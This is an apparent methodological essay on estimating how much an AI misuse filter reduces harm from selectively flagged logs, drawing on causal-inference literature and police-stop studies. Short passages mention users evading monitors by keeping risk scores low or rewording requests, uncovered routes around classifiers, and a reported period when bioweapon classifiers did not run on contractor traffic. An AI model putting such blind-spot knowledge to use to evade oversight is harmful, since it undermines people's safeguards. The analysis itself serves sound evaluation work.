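| Risk score | Share of all conversations | Misuse, filter off | Misuse, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2% | 25% | 5% |
| Low | 98% | 0.102% | 0.102% |

Suppose the log takes 1% of low-scoring conversations in both arms. It takes 80% of high-scoring ones with the filter off and all of them with it on. The misuse rate in the log is then 15.5% without the filter and 3.4% with it, an apparent fall of 78%. The formula restores the correct weights:

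- With the filter off: 0.02 × 25% + 0.98 × 0.102% = 0.6%.
- With the filter on: 0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 0.102% = 0.2%.

This recovers the true fall of 67%, but only because the log contains some low-scoring conversations. If monitors never flag a low score, P(y | f, z, S = 1) is undefined for low-scoring conversations, which make up 98% of the traffic. These conversations account for a sixth of the misuse without the filter and half of the misuse with it. Overlap is therefore necessary for selection as well as for treatment, and a flagged log is most likely to miss the users who keep their scores low.

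*Generalized Adjustment Under Confounding and Selection Biases* (Correa, Tian and Bareinboim, 2018) shows that outside data on only some of the variables can be enough. It describes a drug study in which a genetic condition matters for confounding, and patients with severe headaches are more likely to go to hospital and so enter the data. Adjustment requires both variables, but the researchers need population figures only for headaches, so they don't have to run genetic tests on the general public. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions for this kind of adjustment. One is that the externally measured variables separate Y from S, so this method also fails if there is a direct arrow from Y to S.

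A provider might get around the arrow by recording what the monitor reacted to. Suppose a monitor gives every conversation a second score, M, after reading the answer, and whether a conversation enters the reviewed log depends only on F, R and M. Misuse then affects selection only through M. This doesn't satisfy the selection-backdoor criterion, because M is a consequence of misuse and so fails the second condition. With a randomised filter, however, another result from Bareinboim and colleagues applies:

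P(y | do(f)) = Σ_{r,m} P(y | f, r, m, S = 1) P(r, m | f).

The outside data now have to show the scores separately for each arm, since the filter changes what the monitor reads.

*Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (Hafer and Marx, 2025) extends this approach to data that also have confounding. In its running example, a bank wants to know how income affects loan defaults but can observe defaults only on loans it issued. The bank first fits a regression to the issued loans, using income and other facts it knows about everyone. It then predicts an outcome for each person in the wider population and fits a second regression to those predictions. The estimator is for continuous quantities, so a provider with a yes-or-no outcome would need to adapt it or use the formula directly.

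For a safety filter, the practical obstacle is again a lack of overlap. If reviewers read only conversations in which M exceeds a fixed level, nobody knows the misuse rate below that level. Someone would have to read an audit sample of low-scoring conversations and keep the scores of all other conversations long enough for the analyst to use them.

### Why the odds ratio does not survive

Epidemiologists have long worked with data selected by outcome. In a case-control study, researchers recruit people who have a disease and people who do not, and compare how many in each group had a given exposure. The researchers decide how many sick people to include, so the share of sick people in the study does not measure the risk of disease, but the odds ratio is still correct.

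The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. Among malicious conversations in the example, the odds of success are 1,000 to 4,000 with the filter on and 3,000 to 2,000 with it off. The true odds ratio is therefore 0.25 / 1.5, or 0.167.

Suppose monitors flagged 90% of successes and 10% of failures whether or not the filter was enforcing. The log would contain 900 successes and 400 failures with the filter on, and 2,700 successes and 200 failures with it off. The success rate in the log would be 69% with the filter and 93% without it, compared with true rates of 20% and 60%. But the odds ratio would still be 2.25 / 13.5, or 0.167, because flagging multiplies the odds in both arms by nine.

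The actual log in the example has 100 successes and 4,000 failures with the filter on, so its odds ratio is 0.025 / 13.5, or 0.0019. Write s for the share of each kind of attempt that monitors flag. The general relationship is

logged odds ratio = true odds ratio × (s for successes, filter on × s for failures, filter off) / (s for failures, filter on × s for successes, filter off).

With the numbers from the example, this is 0.167 × (0.1 × 0.1) / (1 × 0.9) = 0.0019. Blocking makes failures ten times as likely to enter the log, and the filter makes successes one-ninth as likely to enter it. Together they make the odds ratio 90 times too small.

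Even when both the filter and the outcome affect flagging, the odds ratio in the flagged logs can still match the one for all conversations if the filter changes the flagging rates of successes and failures by the same factor. If it doubled both rates, for example, the doubling would cancel out. A safety filter is unlikely to change both rates equally, because it logs its own blocks, and a block is a failed attempt. A larger log would have the same distortion, because it comes from how the system keeps records.

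*Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012) derives a condition that holds exactly when a graph allows the odds ratio to be recovered from selected data. A simple case-control graph meets this condition because only the disease affects selection, so exposure and selection are independent given the disease. The base graph fails it because F has its own arrow into S. Epidemiologists can also turn case-control data into absolute risks if they know how common the disease is in the population. Knowing the total amount of misuse would not make this possible for flagged logs, because the filter itself changes what gets flagged.

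Even a correct odds ratio can overstate the filter's effect. The filter cuts the success rate of malicious attempts to a third of its unfiltered level, but the odds ratio for those attempts is about a sixth, because the two measures are close only when the outcome is rare. Across all 500,000 conversations in each arm, misuse is rare and the odds ratio is 0.332, close to the true ratio of rates. Estimating that figure would require the log to include a fair sample of harmless conversations too.

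### The effect within the flagged group

Perhaps an analyst should ask only how the filter affects the conversations that monitors flagged. *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues, 2026) defines this effect separately from the effect in the whole population. It gives the example of a cancer drug, which may do nothing for most people but be highly effective for the patients in a trial, who are the people a drug company is interested in. A provider might likewise care most about conversations that look dangerous.

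A flagged log does not automatically identify this effect either. In the example, 93% of flagged attempts succeed with the filter off and 2.4% with it on. The filter changes who gets flagged, so these percentages describe different groups, and the 91-percentage-point difference between them does not isolate the filter's effect on the success rate of flagged attempts.

This calculation covers the 4,100 flagged conversations in the arm with the filter on, and assumes that nobody succeeds only because the filter was enforcing. Since the arms are alike, about 3,000 of the 5,000 malicious attempts in this arm would have succeeded without the filter, and 1,000 of them succeeded anyway. The filter therefore stopped 2,000 successes. The other 2,000 blocked attempts would have failed regardless. Without the filter, 2,100 of the 4,100 flagged attempts, or 51%, would have succeeded. The filter actually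 lowered this group's success rate by 49 points, and the comparison in the log gives nearly twice that drop. The analyst could not make this correction from the log alone, because it requires the true totals for both arms.

Police records have the same problem. Hünermund and Bareinboim cite Knox and colleagues, who criticize studies of racial bias in what officers do after stopping someone. People appear in these records only if an officer stopped them, and race may have affected that decision. If officers stop members of a minority on weaker grounds, the minority members in the data already differ from the other people in it at the time of the stop.

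The remedy is to select the recorded group before the filter can affect who is in it. Suppose the provider records every conversation with a high risk score, using the same cutoff whether or not the filter is enforcing, and ignores all later flags. Then neither F nor Y affects S. The coin toss still makes the two arms alike within the recorded group, so comparing them directly gives the filter's effect on high-scoring conversations. With the scores from the earlier table, misuse in that group falls from 25% to 5%, or by 80%. This result is valid for the recorded 2% of traffic, but it is larger than the 67% fall in the whole population because the filter does nothing about low-scoring misuse.

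*Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (2025) approaches selected experimental data through counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened to particular cases under a different treatment. The question about the 4,100 flagged conversations is also counterfactual. The analyst wants to know what would have happened without the filter in conversations selected partly because of what happened with it. Randomising the filter reveals each arm's overall success rate, but not the missing outcomes of a group selected afterwards.

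Qiu and colleagues focus on the harder problem of inferring effects for everyone from data on the selected group. They require in general that any two candidate explanations with different average effects also predict different selected data. A graph alone often cannot guarantee this, so they also restrict the probability distributions. For instance, if the logarithm of a density is a polynomial, the part of the curve that remains after selection can determine the rest. With these restrictions, they can identify effects in some cases where earlier graphical methods could not.

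Their results assume no hidden confounding, which a randomised filter would satisfy, and overlap between treatments before selection. The examples also use continuous outcomes with smooth densities, whereas misuse is a yes-or-no outcome. An analyst could try something similar by assuming that a known curve relates misuse to the risk score. But extrapolating above the threshold t already gave very different answers depending on the curve. Extending a curve to conversations that nobody reviewed would be at least as risky, because users can change how they write to avoid review.

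### Contractor traffic with no blocks and no log

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a case in which selection removed one side of the comparison. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

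A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging. When a contractor sent a message that should have raised a flag, no reviewer received a record of it. Because S was 0 whenever F was 0, the log contained no data for estimating P(y | F = 0, S = 1), and no reweighting of the flagged conversations could have supplied that rate.

In the same setting, the log from the earlier experiment would show 4,100 flagged conversations and 100 successes with the filter on, and none of either with it off. Someone who assumed that no flags meant no misuse would wrongly conclude that the filter caused every recorded case.

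The gap also affects the record of treatment. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk in its previous risk report, published in February 2026. An analyst relying on the company's stated policy at the time could easily have marked this traffic as filtered. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that when people say they got around the classifiers, they probably used a route that the classifiers did not cover. If so, some misuse that looks like a failure of an enforcing filter belongs under F = 0. Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have similar problems it did not know about.

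The raw transcripts had survived, so Anthropic could investigate afterwards. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people had sent during the period to flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 transcripts and a random 30 of the red-teaming ones. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

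This is reassuring evidence about the contractors, and much better than an empty log. Screening all the traffic with one model kept a filter from deciding which conversations to record. But staff read only flagged transcripts, so the result depends on how rarely Sonnet 5 misses harmful content. The random sample of red-teaming transcripts is also small, at 30 of 378. If about a tenth of the 378 had been concerning, the sample would still have had roughly a 5% chance of containing none.

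Even a perfect review would not show what the public would do without a filter. Contractors came to the platforms to do paid work, and many of their conversations were short. Most members of the public choose their own tasks, and someone who wants a weapon can return as often as they need to. Contractor status therefore determined whether the filter ran (F) and is related to intent (U), which creates the fork F ← contractor status → U → Y. Adjusting for contractor status would close this path but leave no overlap, because the filter ran on the public's traffic and on none of the contractors'.

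Vetting does not explain the low rate of misuse very well. Outside vendors did the screening, and Anthropic acknowledged that many of these vendors could not have stopped even the less capable attackers it worries about. It also said a malicious person could probably have been hired, for instance as a red-teamer. In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. More likely, very few of the 50,000 wanted a biological weapon. If none did, the filter would have prevented no misuse among them, but it could still prevent a lot of misuse by the public.

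## The case for the front-door criterion, and why blocks usually break it

Adjusting for account age fails when unrecorded intent (U) affects both the filter setting (F) and misuse (Y). The front-door criterion can sometimes solve this problem without any record of intent. It uses a recorded step between the treatment (here, the filter setting) and the outcome (misuse), and the treatment's whole effect must pass through that step. The obvious candidate is the block (B), which the provider's software can log every time. To give the method its best chance, we again assume that the provider keeps every conversation and labels its outcome correctly.

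### Smoking, tar and cancer

Pearl illustrates the criterion with smoking. Suppose, as Fisher suggested, that a gene makes people more likely to smoke and to develop lung cancer. If smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, and researchers can measure the tar, they can still estimate smoking's effect on cancer in two parts.

Guo, Wen and Shpitser (2026), in *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding*, give the three conditions in their current form. Applied to smoking, they are:

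- Tar lies on every directed path from smoking to cancer, so smoking has no other way of causing it.
- No back-door path between smoking and tar is open. The gene, for instance, must not affect tar except by making people smoke.
- Smoking closes every back-door path between tar and cancer. Among people with the same smoking status, nothing that affects tar may also affect cancer by another route.

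Write x for smoking, m for tar and y for cancer. Since no back-door path connects smoking and tar, the effect of smoking on tar is simply the observed relationship:

P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x).

The effect of tar on cancer takes more work, because the path tar ← smoking ← gene → cancer is open. Adjusting for smoking closes it:

P(y | do(m)) = Σ_x' P(y | m, x') P(x').

Here x' runs over smokers and non-smokers, whichever value of x we are asking about. Smoking acts only through tar, so we can combine the two results by weighting the cancer rate at each level of tar by how often smoking status x produces that level:

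P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x' P(y | m, x') P(x').

In an invented population, half the people smoke.

| | Share with tar | Cancer rate with tar | Cancer rate without tar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 90% | 14% | 9% |
| Non-smokers | 10% | 8% | 3% |

Overall, 13.5% of smokers and 3.5% of non-smokers develop cancer, a gap of 10 percentage points. To find the effect of tar, we average over smokers and non-smokers, giving each group equal weight. If everyone had tar, the cancer rate would be 11%, and if nobody had it, 6%. If everyone smoked, 90% would have tar and the rate would be 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 6% = 10.5%. If nobody smoked, it would be 6.5%. Smoking therefore adds 4 points, and the other 6 points of the gap come from the gene, which the researchers never measured.

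*The Paper of How* (Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler, 2024) reports two objections even to this example: smoking may cause cancer in ways that don't involve tar, and a hazardous workplace may cause both tar and cancer. The calculation also uses cancer rates for smokers without tar and non-smokers with it, so both groups have to exist. Pearl later added this as a separate requirement. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) writes it as 0 < Pr(D = 1 | M) < 1, which means every level of the intermediate step must include both treated and untreated cases.

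### Blocks as the intermediate step

For a safety filter, F takes the place of smoking, B of tar and U of the gene:

P(y | do(f)) = Σ_b P(b | f) Σ_f' P(y | b, f') P(f').

This formula is useful only when intent influences F, because an analyst can compare the two arms directly when a coin toss sets F.

The formula requires the filter to reduce misuse only by blocking. Someone who hears about the filter and stays away is never blocked, so this deterrence is a direct path from F to Y. Glynn and Kashin, in *Front-door Difference-in-Differences Estimators*, faced a similar problem in studying early voting in Florida. Early voting shortens the queues on election day, so it may raise turnout among people who never vote early, and a front-door estimate would miss that effect. In the invented month where ten users heard about the filter and stayed away, the filter prevented 55 cases of misuse, but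 only 45 of them through blocks, and the front-door formula could have found at most those 45.

The risk score (R) causes a more serious problem. The path B ← R ← U → Y is open, and holding F fixed does not close it, because F is not on this path. When intent also influences F, the path F ← U → R → B confounds the effect of the filter on blocks as well. The smoking example would have the same problem if the gene made lungs retain tar. Guo and colleagues describe a common criticism of the front-door criterion in practice, which is that the hidden causes that make people want to use it usually affect the intermediate step too. They note that the effect is then generally not identifiable.

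An analyst who ignored the problem could get a badly wrong answer. No blocks occur with the filter off, so the full formula lacks one of the rates it requires. Both Bellemare and colleagues and Glynn and Kashin show that in such cases the front-door method can still give the effect on the treated units, if its other conditions hold. For conversations where the filter was enforcing, this is

P(y | F = 1) − P(y | F = 1, B = 0).

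The reasoning is that without the filter no conversation would be blocked, so the unblocked conversations show what would have happened in every conversation.

In the earlier example with high and low risk scores, suppose the filter blocks every high-scoring conversation, and 5% of those users still get forbidden help from the weaker model. The filter then cuts misuse from 0.6% to 0.2% across all filtered conversations, and misuse among the unblocked ones is 0.102%. But the formula gives an increase of about 0.1 percentage points, as though the filter had nearly doubled misuse.

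*Front-Door Adjustment*, a set of lecture slides by Fosse (2016), gives the error in a simplified case as the effect of the hidden cause multiplied by an imbalance, minus any direct effect of the treatment. The imbalance is how much more common the hidden cause is among all treated units than among those that missed the intermediate step. In the filter example, the misuse rates without the filter are 25% for the conversations it would block and 0.102% for the rest. Multiplying the difference by the 2% share of blocked conversations gives an error of 0.5 points, more than the true effect of 0.4. A more accurate classifier tends to make this error larger, because the conversations it blocks differ more from the rest.

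### Adding the risk score

The score is in the log, so the analyst can hold it fixed. This closes both B ← R ← U → Y and F ← U → R → B. Guo and colleagues give a version of the formula for cases where the common cause of treatment, intermediate step and outcome is on record. Here R can take that cause's place, because intent affects blocks only through the score:

P(y | do(f)) = Σ_r P(r) Σ_b P(b | f, r) Σ_f' P(y | b, f', r) P(f' | r).

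If the filter always blocks when the score is at or above the threshold t, only two of the four combinations of filter and block occur at those scores.

| Scores of t or more | Blocked | Not blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on | All conversations | None |
| Filter off | None | All conversations |

Calculating misuse with the filter on requires the misuse rate among conversations blocked while the filter was off, and calculating misuse with it off requires the rate among high-scoring conversations that passed while it was enforcing. Neither group exists. The version of the formula for treated units fails too, because it also uses the second group. Conversations scoring below t are never blocked, so the filter has an effect only at scores where the formula has no usable data.

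Variation in F solved the earlier overlap problem at a fixed threshold, but it can't help here. At scores of t or more, a conversation is blocked exactly when the filter is on, so comparing blocked with unblocked conversations is the same as comparing filtered with unfiltered ones. Intent confounds that comparison, and the analyst turned to the front-door criterion to avoid this confounding.

A flagged log makes the error worse. In the coin-toss example, the log held 4,000 blocked failures and 100 unblocked successes from the arm with the filter on. Misuse is 2.4% among all these conversations, but 100% among the unblocked ones because monitors had picked out attempts that worked. The formula for treated units therefore gives a fall of 98 points, when the true fall for this group was 49. If the provider reviewed no conversations that passed the enforcing filter, B would equal F in every record,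 and no formula could separate them.

### Job training and shared rides

Few researchers have used the front-door criterion on real data. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* describes it as virtually absent from the social sciences. Epidemiology has some recent examples, and *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (2025) cites a study of chronic pain's effect on mortality, with opioid prescriptions as the intermediate step. Two other applications show what a usable intermediate step looks like.

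Glynn and Kashin tested the method against an experiment. The National JTPA Study evaluated an American job-training programme and had a randomised control group and a separate group of eligible people who did not take part. The treatment was signing up, the intermediate step was enrolling, and the outcome was earnings over 18 months. Of the adult men who signed up and were accepted, 42.7% never enrolled. Glynn and Kashin compared the earnings of men who enrolled with those of men who signed up but never enrolled, then multiplied the difference by the share who enrolled. They used no data on people who had not signed up.

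This gave an effect of $1,375, inside the experiment's 95% confidence interval. The conditions did not hold exactly, because men who turn up for training are probably more diligent, and diligence also raises earnings. To remove this bias, Glynn and Kashin subtracted the earnings gap between the two groups before the programme, which lowered the estimate to $1,345, slightly closer to the experimental result. Among married men, the front-door estimates were a little too high with every set of covariates, but always closer to the experimental result than estimates from ordinary adjustment based on the eligible non-participants.

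That success depended on the bias being small. In the Florida study, Glynn and Kashin set aside their simple front-door estimates as implausibly large, because people who had voted early before were likely to vote anyway. Blocks are more like the Florida case than the job-training one. Diligent men may earn somewhat more than others, but in the filter example the blocked conversations would have led to misuse about 245 times as often as the rest.

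Bellemare and colleagues looked for a case where the conditions held. They studied 95.7 million Uber and Lyft rides in Chicago in 2019 to see whether agreeing to share a ride makes people tip less. Riders tipped on 20.4% of ordinary rides and 8.7% of rides they had agreed to share. But thrifty people may be more likely to choose the cheaper service and also to tip less, and the data don't record thrift.

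The intermediate step was whether the passenger actually shared the car. In 30% of the rides where the passenger had agreed to share, the app found no match and the passenger rode alone. These passengers tipped 9.2% of the time, compared with 8.6% for those who shared, so most of the tipping gap between passengers who agreed to share and those who didn't was there even without sharing. The full analysis controlled for the fare and for each combination of origin, destination and two-hour period. Agreeing to share raised the chance of sharing by 67.7 percentage points, and sharing lowered the chance of a tip by 1.15 points. Multiplying these gives an effect of −0.78 points, while an ordinary regression with the same controls gave −6.28.

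This study had no experiment to check its estimate against. It also assumes that passengers who agree to share but ride alone tip as they would have on an ordinary ride, which would be wrong if, say, an unexpected solo ride made them more generous. The assumption about the intermediate step is more convincing, because the app's matching depends on which other passengers are nearby and heading the same way, and has little to do with a passenger's generosity once time and place are fixed.

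Bellemare and colleagues suggest that technology companies could use the method wherever users choose a treatment and an algorithm then determines an intermediate step. A safety filter fits that description, but its algorithm decides by reading what the user wrote. Both studies also had a large group that took the treatment but missed the intermediate step. A filter with a fixed threshold blocks every high-scoring conversation, so it leaves no such group.

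### What could separate blocks from the filter

A provider would need some high-scoring conversations to pass an enforcing filter for reasons unrelated to intent. Classifier failures could supply them. Suppose the classifier times out on one high-scoring conversation in a hundred, the system lets the conversation through, and the provider scores it afterwards. Of the 500,000 conversations in the filtered arm, 10,000 have high scores, so 100 would pass and about 25 of them would end in misuse. That 25% rate is 20 points higher than the 5% rate among blocked conversations. Multiplying the difference by the 2% share of high-scoring conversations gives the true effect of 0.4 points.

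The failures restore overlap for the treated units, and adjusting for the score closes the path through intent. With only 100 such conversations, the 20-point difference has a margin of error of eight or nine points either way. The timeouts would also have to be unrelated to intent among conversations with the same score. This assumption could fail if long conversations time out more often and persistent attackers have longer conversations. A system that refuses requests when its classifier is down would produce no such cases.

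An outage that stops the filter for everyone for an hour, by contrast, changes F itself. If its timing is effectively random, the analyst can compare that hour directly with other hours and doesn't need the front-door formula.

Inconsistent verdicts could serve the same purpose as timeouts. Bellemare and colleagues list medical screening as a possible front-door application because tests such as prenatal ultrasound sometimes miss a condition or report one that isn't there. Fable 5's second classifier is a language model, and if its verdict on the same text varies between runs, some blocks depend partly on chance. The provider could rerun it many times to estimate each conversation's probability of a block, then compare blocked and unblocked conversations with the same probability. This would work only for borderline requests, because the classifier would presumably give the same verdict every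 time on the most blatant requests.

Blocks by a second system would fill the other empty cell in the table. A partner exempt from the cyber filter might still be subject to a biology filter, so some of its conversations could end in a block even though F = 0 for the cyber filter. Those conversations would let the analyst estimate P(y | B = 1, F = 0, r), which the full formula requires. But the second filter also reads the text, so the analyst would have to adjust for its score as well, or the path from intent to blocks would open again. The two kinds of block would also need to affect the user in the same way. If one refuses the request and the other sends it to a weaker model, their misuse rates are not interchangeable.

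Analysts can also use Glynn and Kashin's differencing method if the provider once ran the classifier without enforcing its verdicts. In the example, the gap in misuse between high and low scores shrinks by 20 points once the provider enforces them, which again gives the correct effect. The method removes the bias from the score, but the analyst has to assume that the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. Fable 5 had no public period without its filters in which to measure the original gap.

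If the score did not capture everything that links intent to blocks, two proxies for intent might fill the gap. Guo and colleagues prove that suitable proxies allow the effect to be identified even when the hidden cause, here intent, affects the intermediate step, here blocks. In one version of their result, one proxy may be related to the filter but must have no separate link to misuse, such as the purpose a user states when signing up. The other may be related to misuse but must have no link to the filter or blocks except through intent, and an outside report about the user might qualify. The proxies must also vary enough with intent to distinguish its different forms, and no test can confirm this from the data. Guo and colleagues tried their estimators on simulated data. The method would not solve the overlap problem, because its equations still use the misuse rate for every combination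 of filter and block.

Deterrence would remain a problem even with perfect proxies and many random failures. The criterion allows several intermediate steps at once, so a provider could also record which users changed their wording after reading about the filter, if it could identify them. But the log would still omit people who decided not to open a conversation.

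## The view that flagged records cannot support an estimate

Both the back-door and the front-door formula need rates that a flagged log does not contain. A sceptic would say that no better formula exists. If many different effects could have produced the same log, an honest analyst reports all of them, even when the range is too wide to show whether the filter helps. In this approach, called *partial identification*, the data and the assumptions narrow an effect to an interval rather than a single value.

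Researchers have worked out the argument most fully for police stop records, which leave out the people whom officers saw and let pass.

### The people whom officers let pass

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) asked in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* whether stop records can show how a civilian's race affects an officer's use of force. Their unit of analysis is the encounter, which begins when an officer sees a civilian. They imagine replacing that civilian with someone of another race who is doing the same thing at the same place and time, so they don't have to define what changing a person's race would mean.

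In their graph, race (D) affects whether the officer makes a stop (M) and whether the officer uses force (Y). The officer's suspicion (U), which no record captures, affects both decisions:

D → M → Y, with D → Y, U → M and U → Y.

The stop (M) is a collider on the path D → M ← U → Y. Police records contain only encounters that led to a stop (M = 1), so this path is open in any analysis of those records.

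Knox and colleagues sort encounters into *principal strata*, groups defined by what the officer would do if the civilian were of one race or the other. An encounter's stratum does not depend on the civilian's actual race. Nobody can observe the stratum directly, because each encounter involves only one civilian.

| | Officer would stop a white civilian | Officer would let a white civilian pass |
|---|---|---|
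| **Officer would stop a minority civilian** | Always-stop, such as an assault | Minority-only stop, such as jaywalking |
| **Officer would let a minority civilian pass** | White-only stop, probably rare | Never-stop, with nothing suspicious |

If white-only stops don't exist, every white civilian in the records was in an always-stop encounter. Some of the minority civilians were stopped for assault and others for jaywalking. Officers presumably use force more often in assaults, so the records could show more force against white civilians even if officers treated minority civilians worse at every stage.

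In an invented example, officers use force in 24% of 1,000 minority stops and in 20% of white stops, a gap of 4 percentage points. Suppose officers would not have stopped 320 of the minority civilians if those civilians had been white. Those 320 would then have faced no force, and the other 680 would have faced it at the white rate of 20%, or 136 times. Officers used force 240 times, so race accounts for 104 cases, an effect of 10.4 percentage points rather than the 4 points seen in the stop records.

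Write ρ for the share of minority stops that officers would not have made if the civilian had been white. The calculation is then

effect among minority stops = gap in recorded force rates + ρ × force rate in white stops.

It relies on four assumptions:

- **Mandatory reporting.** Officers never use force without recording a stop.
- **Monotonicity.** Officers never stop a white civilian in circumstances where they would let a minority civilian pass.
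- **Severity.** Force is at least as likely in always-stop encounters as in minority-only ones.
- **Ignorability.** Given recorded facts such as place and time, officers meet minority and white civilians in comparable circumstances.

Knox and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the recorded gap understates the effect of race whenever officers make any minority-only stops, except in edge cases such as officers never using force on white civilians. Adding control variables would not fix this, because the bias remains even when ignorability holds.

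The records also provide almost no information about ρ, since any value from zero to just below one could have produced the same data. Given a value for ρ, the formula yields a single number for the effect among minority stops, but the effect among all stops, white and minority together, can still only be narrowed to an interval.

### The New York figures

Knox and colleagues applied their method to a 2019 study by the economist Roland Fryer, which used about 5 million records of pedestrian stops in New York City from 2003 to 2013. They took ρ from earlier research by Gelman, Fagan and Kiss, which implied that differences in criminality, as measured by past arrests, could not explain 32% of stops of Black civilians. Another study, which compared how often stops of Black and white civilians turned up evidence of a crime, implied a share of at least 34%.

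| | Assuming no discriminatory stops | With ρ = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| Black and Hispanic civilians handcuffed because of race | 10,000 | about 56,000 |
| Black and Hispanic civilians on whom officers laid hands because of race | 75,000 | about 307,000 |
| Share of all force against these groups that was discriminatory | 10% | 39% |
| Extra handcuffings per 1,000 stops, Black compared with white civilians | 3.9 | at least 15.5 |

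These corrections are large and depend heavily on ρ. Halving ρ would halve the correction, so the discriminatory share of force would be about 25% instead of 39%. The two estimates of ρ agree closely, which is some reassurance, and Knox and colleagues consider 0.32 conservative because past arrests may themselves reflect discrimination. But both estimates come from the same kind of police records, and we cannot use those records to test the assumption of ignorability. I trust the direction of the correction more than the figure of 39%.

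To estimate the effect of race across all encounters, including those without a stop, it would be enough to also know how many minority civilians and how many white civilians the officers encountered. Officers don't use force on people they don't stop, so the force rate in all encounters is the force rate in stops multiplied by the share of encounters that led to a stop.

### Can a weaker condition be enough?

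Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, replied that selected records can still answer some questions. They consider a prosecutor who reads an arrested person's file and decides whether to press charges. The arresting officer may have discriminated, but the arrest happened before the prosecutor learned the person's race, so the prosecutor's perception of race cannot have affected it. A researcher can therefore ask how perceived race affects charging among arrested people, and leave discrimination in the arrests as a separate question.

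Let M = 1 mean that an officer made an arrest, Z the race that the prosecutor perceives, X the recorded facts, and Y(z, 1) the charging decision if the prosecutor perceived race z. The condition, which they call *subset ignorability*, is

Y(z, 1) ⫫ Z | X, M = 1,

where ⫫ means "is independent of". Among arrested people with the same recorded facts, those whom the prosecutor perceives as Black and those perceived as white must have the same chance of being charged under any given perception. If overlap also holds, the researcher can compare charging rates within each level of X and average the differences over the arrested group. No data on people whom officers did not arrest are necessary.

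The condition can fail if, for example, prosecutors read witness statements that the researcher doesn't have, and these are more common in cases with white defendants. Gaebler and colleagues treat this as the familiar problem of a missing covariate. They applied the method to about 20,000 felony arrests in one large county.

*Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020), a rejoinder, examines what subset ignorability would require when the same officer makes the stop and then decides whether to use force. The assault and jaywalking examples come from this paper. If there are no white-only stops, subset ignorability requires officers to be exactly as likely to use force on jaywalkers as on people committing assault.

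If white-only stops do exist, the condition holds only if the average rate at which officers would use force against minority civilians is the same for the mix of encounters in minority stops as for the mix in white stops. In one of the paper's examples, a third of minority stops are for assault and the rest for jaywalking, while two-thirds of white stops are for assault and the rest are white-only. Suppose officers would use force against a minority civilian in 100% of assaults, 75% of jaywalking cases and 50% of white-only cases. Both mixes then average 83.3%, so the condition holds. If the jaywalking figure were 80%, the average would be 86.7% for minority stops and 83.3% for white stops, and the condition would fail.

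Even randomly assigning civilians to officers would not guarantee this balance, because the officers would still decide whom to stop. Knox and colleagues show that if officers also meet minority and white civilians in different circumstances, the bias from selection must exactly cancel the bias from those differences for the estimate to be unbiased.

They also list cases in which the condition holds automatically, such as when race has no effect on stops, or when no unrecorded factor affects both the stop and the use of force. The prosecutor example can fit the second case. If the prosecutor knows only what is in the file, and the researcher has the same file, the officer's private suspicion can affect the charging decision only through information the researcher also has. But an officer who stops someone and then uses force brings the same suspicion to both decisions, and Gaebler and colleagues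 accept that this is a hard case.

So Gaebler and colleagues are right about the prosecutor, provided the file is complete, and Knox and colleagues are right about the officer. But I think the rejoinder puts too much weight on exact balance. Almost no study without random assignment has a bias of exactly zero, and such studies can still be useful if the bias is small. The stronger objection is that the bias is probably large when one officer makes both decisions, as the New York figures suggest. According to *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024), most studies of race and policing have ignored the problems that selection bias and unmeasured confounding cause.

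### From stops to flags

For a safety filter, the filter setting (F) corresponds to race, the flag (S) to the stop, misuse (Y) to force, and intent (U) to suspicion. The principal strata are conversations that would be logged under both settings, only with the filter on, only with it off, or never. Some of the four assumptions carry over better than others.

| Assumption | Meaning for a filter | Does it hold? |
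|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | No misuse goes unflagged | No |
| Monotonicity | Any conversation flagged without the filter would also be flagged with it | It can fail |
| Severity | Misuse is at least as likely in always-flagged conversations as in those flagged only with the filter on | Plausible, since the latter include harmless requests near the threshold |
| Ignorability | The two arms contain comparable conversations | Yes, if a coin toss sets the filter |

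Monotonicity assumes that any conversation flagged with the filter off would also be flagged with it on. This seems safe because an enforcing filter adds flags of its own. In the two-arm example, a coin toss decides whether the filter is on, and each arm has 500,000 conversations. Monitors flag 2,900 malicious conversations with the filter off and 4,100 with it on, and everything in the log is consistent with monotonicity.

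But suppose the 1,000 users who succeed with the filter on would also have succeeded without it. With the filter off, monitors miss only 300 successes in total, so they would have flagged at least 700 of these users. With it on, they flag only 100, so at least 600 are flagged only when the filter is off. These users might disguise their requests only when a filter is enforcing.

The failure of mandatory reporting is more serious. A police researcher knows that nobody whom officers let pass experienced force, but an unflagged conversation may be the successful misuse that the analyst wants to count. A provider that knows its total traffic could apply the police formula for all encounters, but this would count only flagged misuse, which is 2,700 cases with the filter off and 100 with it on. The resulting estimate would be 2,600 cases prevented, when the filter prevented 2,000.

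No general rule gives the direction of the error either. For police records, the four assumptions guarantee that the usual comparison understates discrimination, but an estimate from a flagged log can be wrong in either direction, as the earlier counts of all flags and of flagged successes were.

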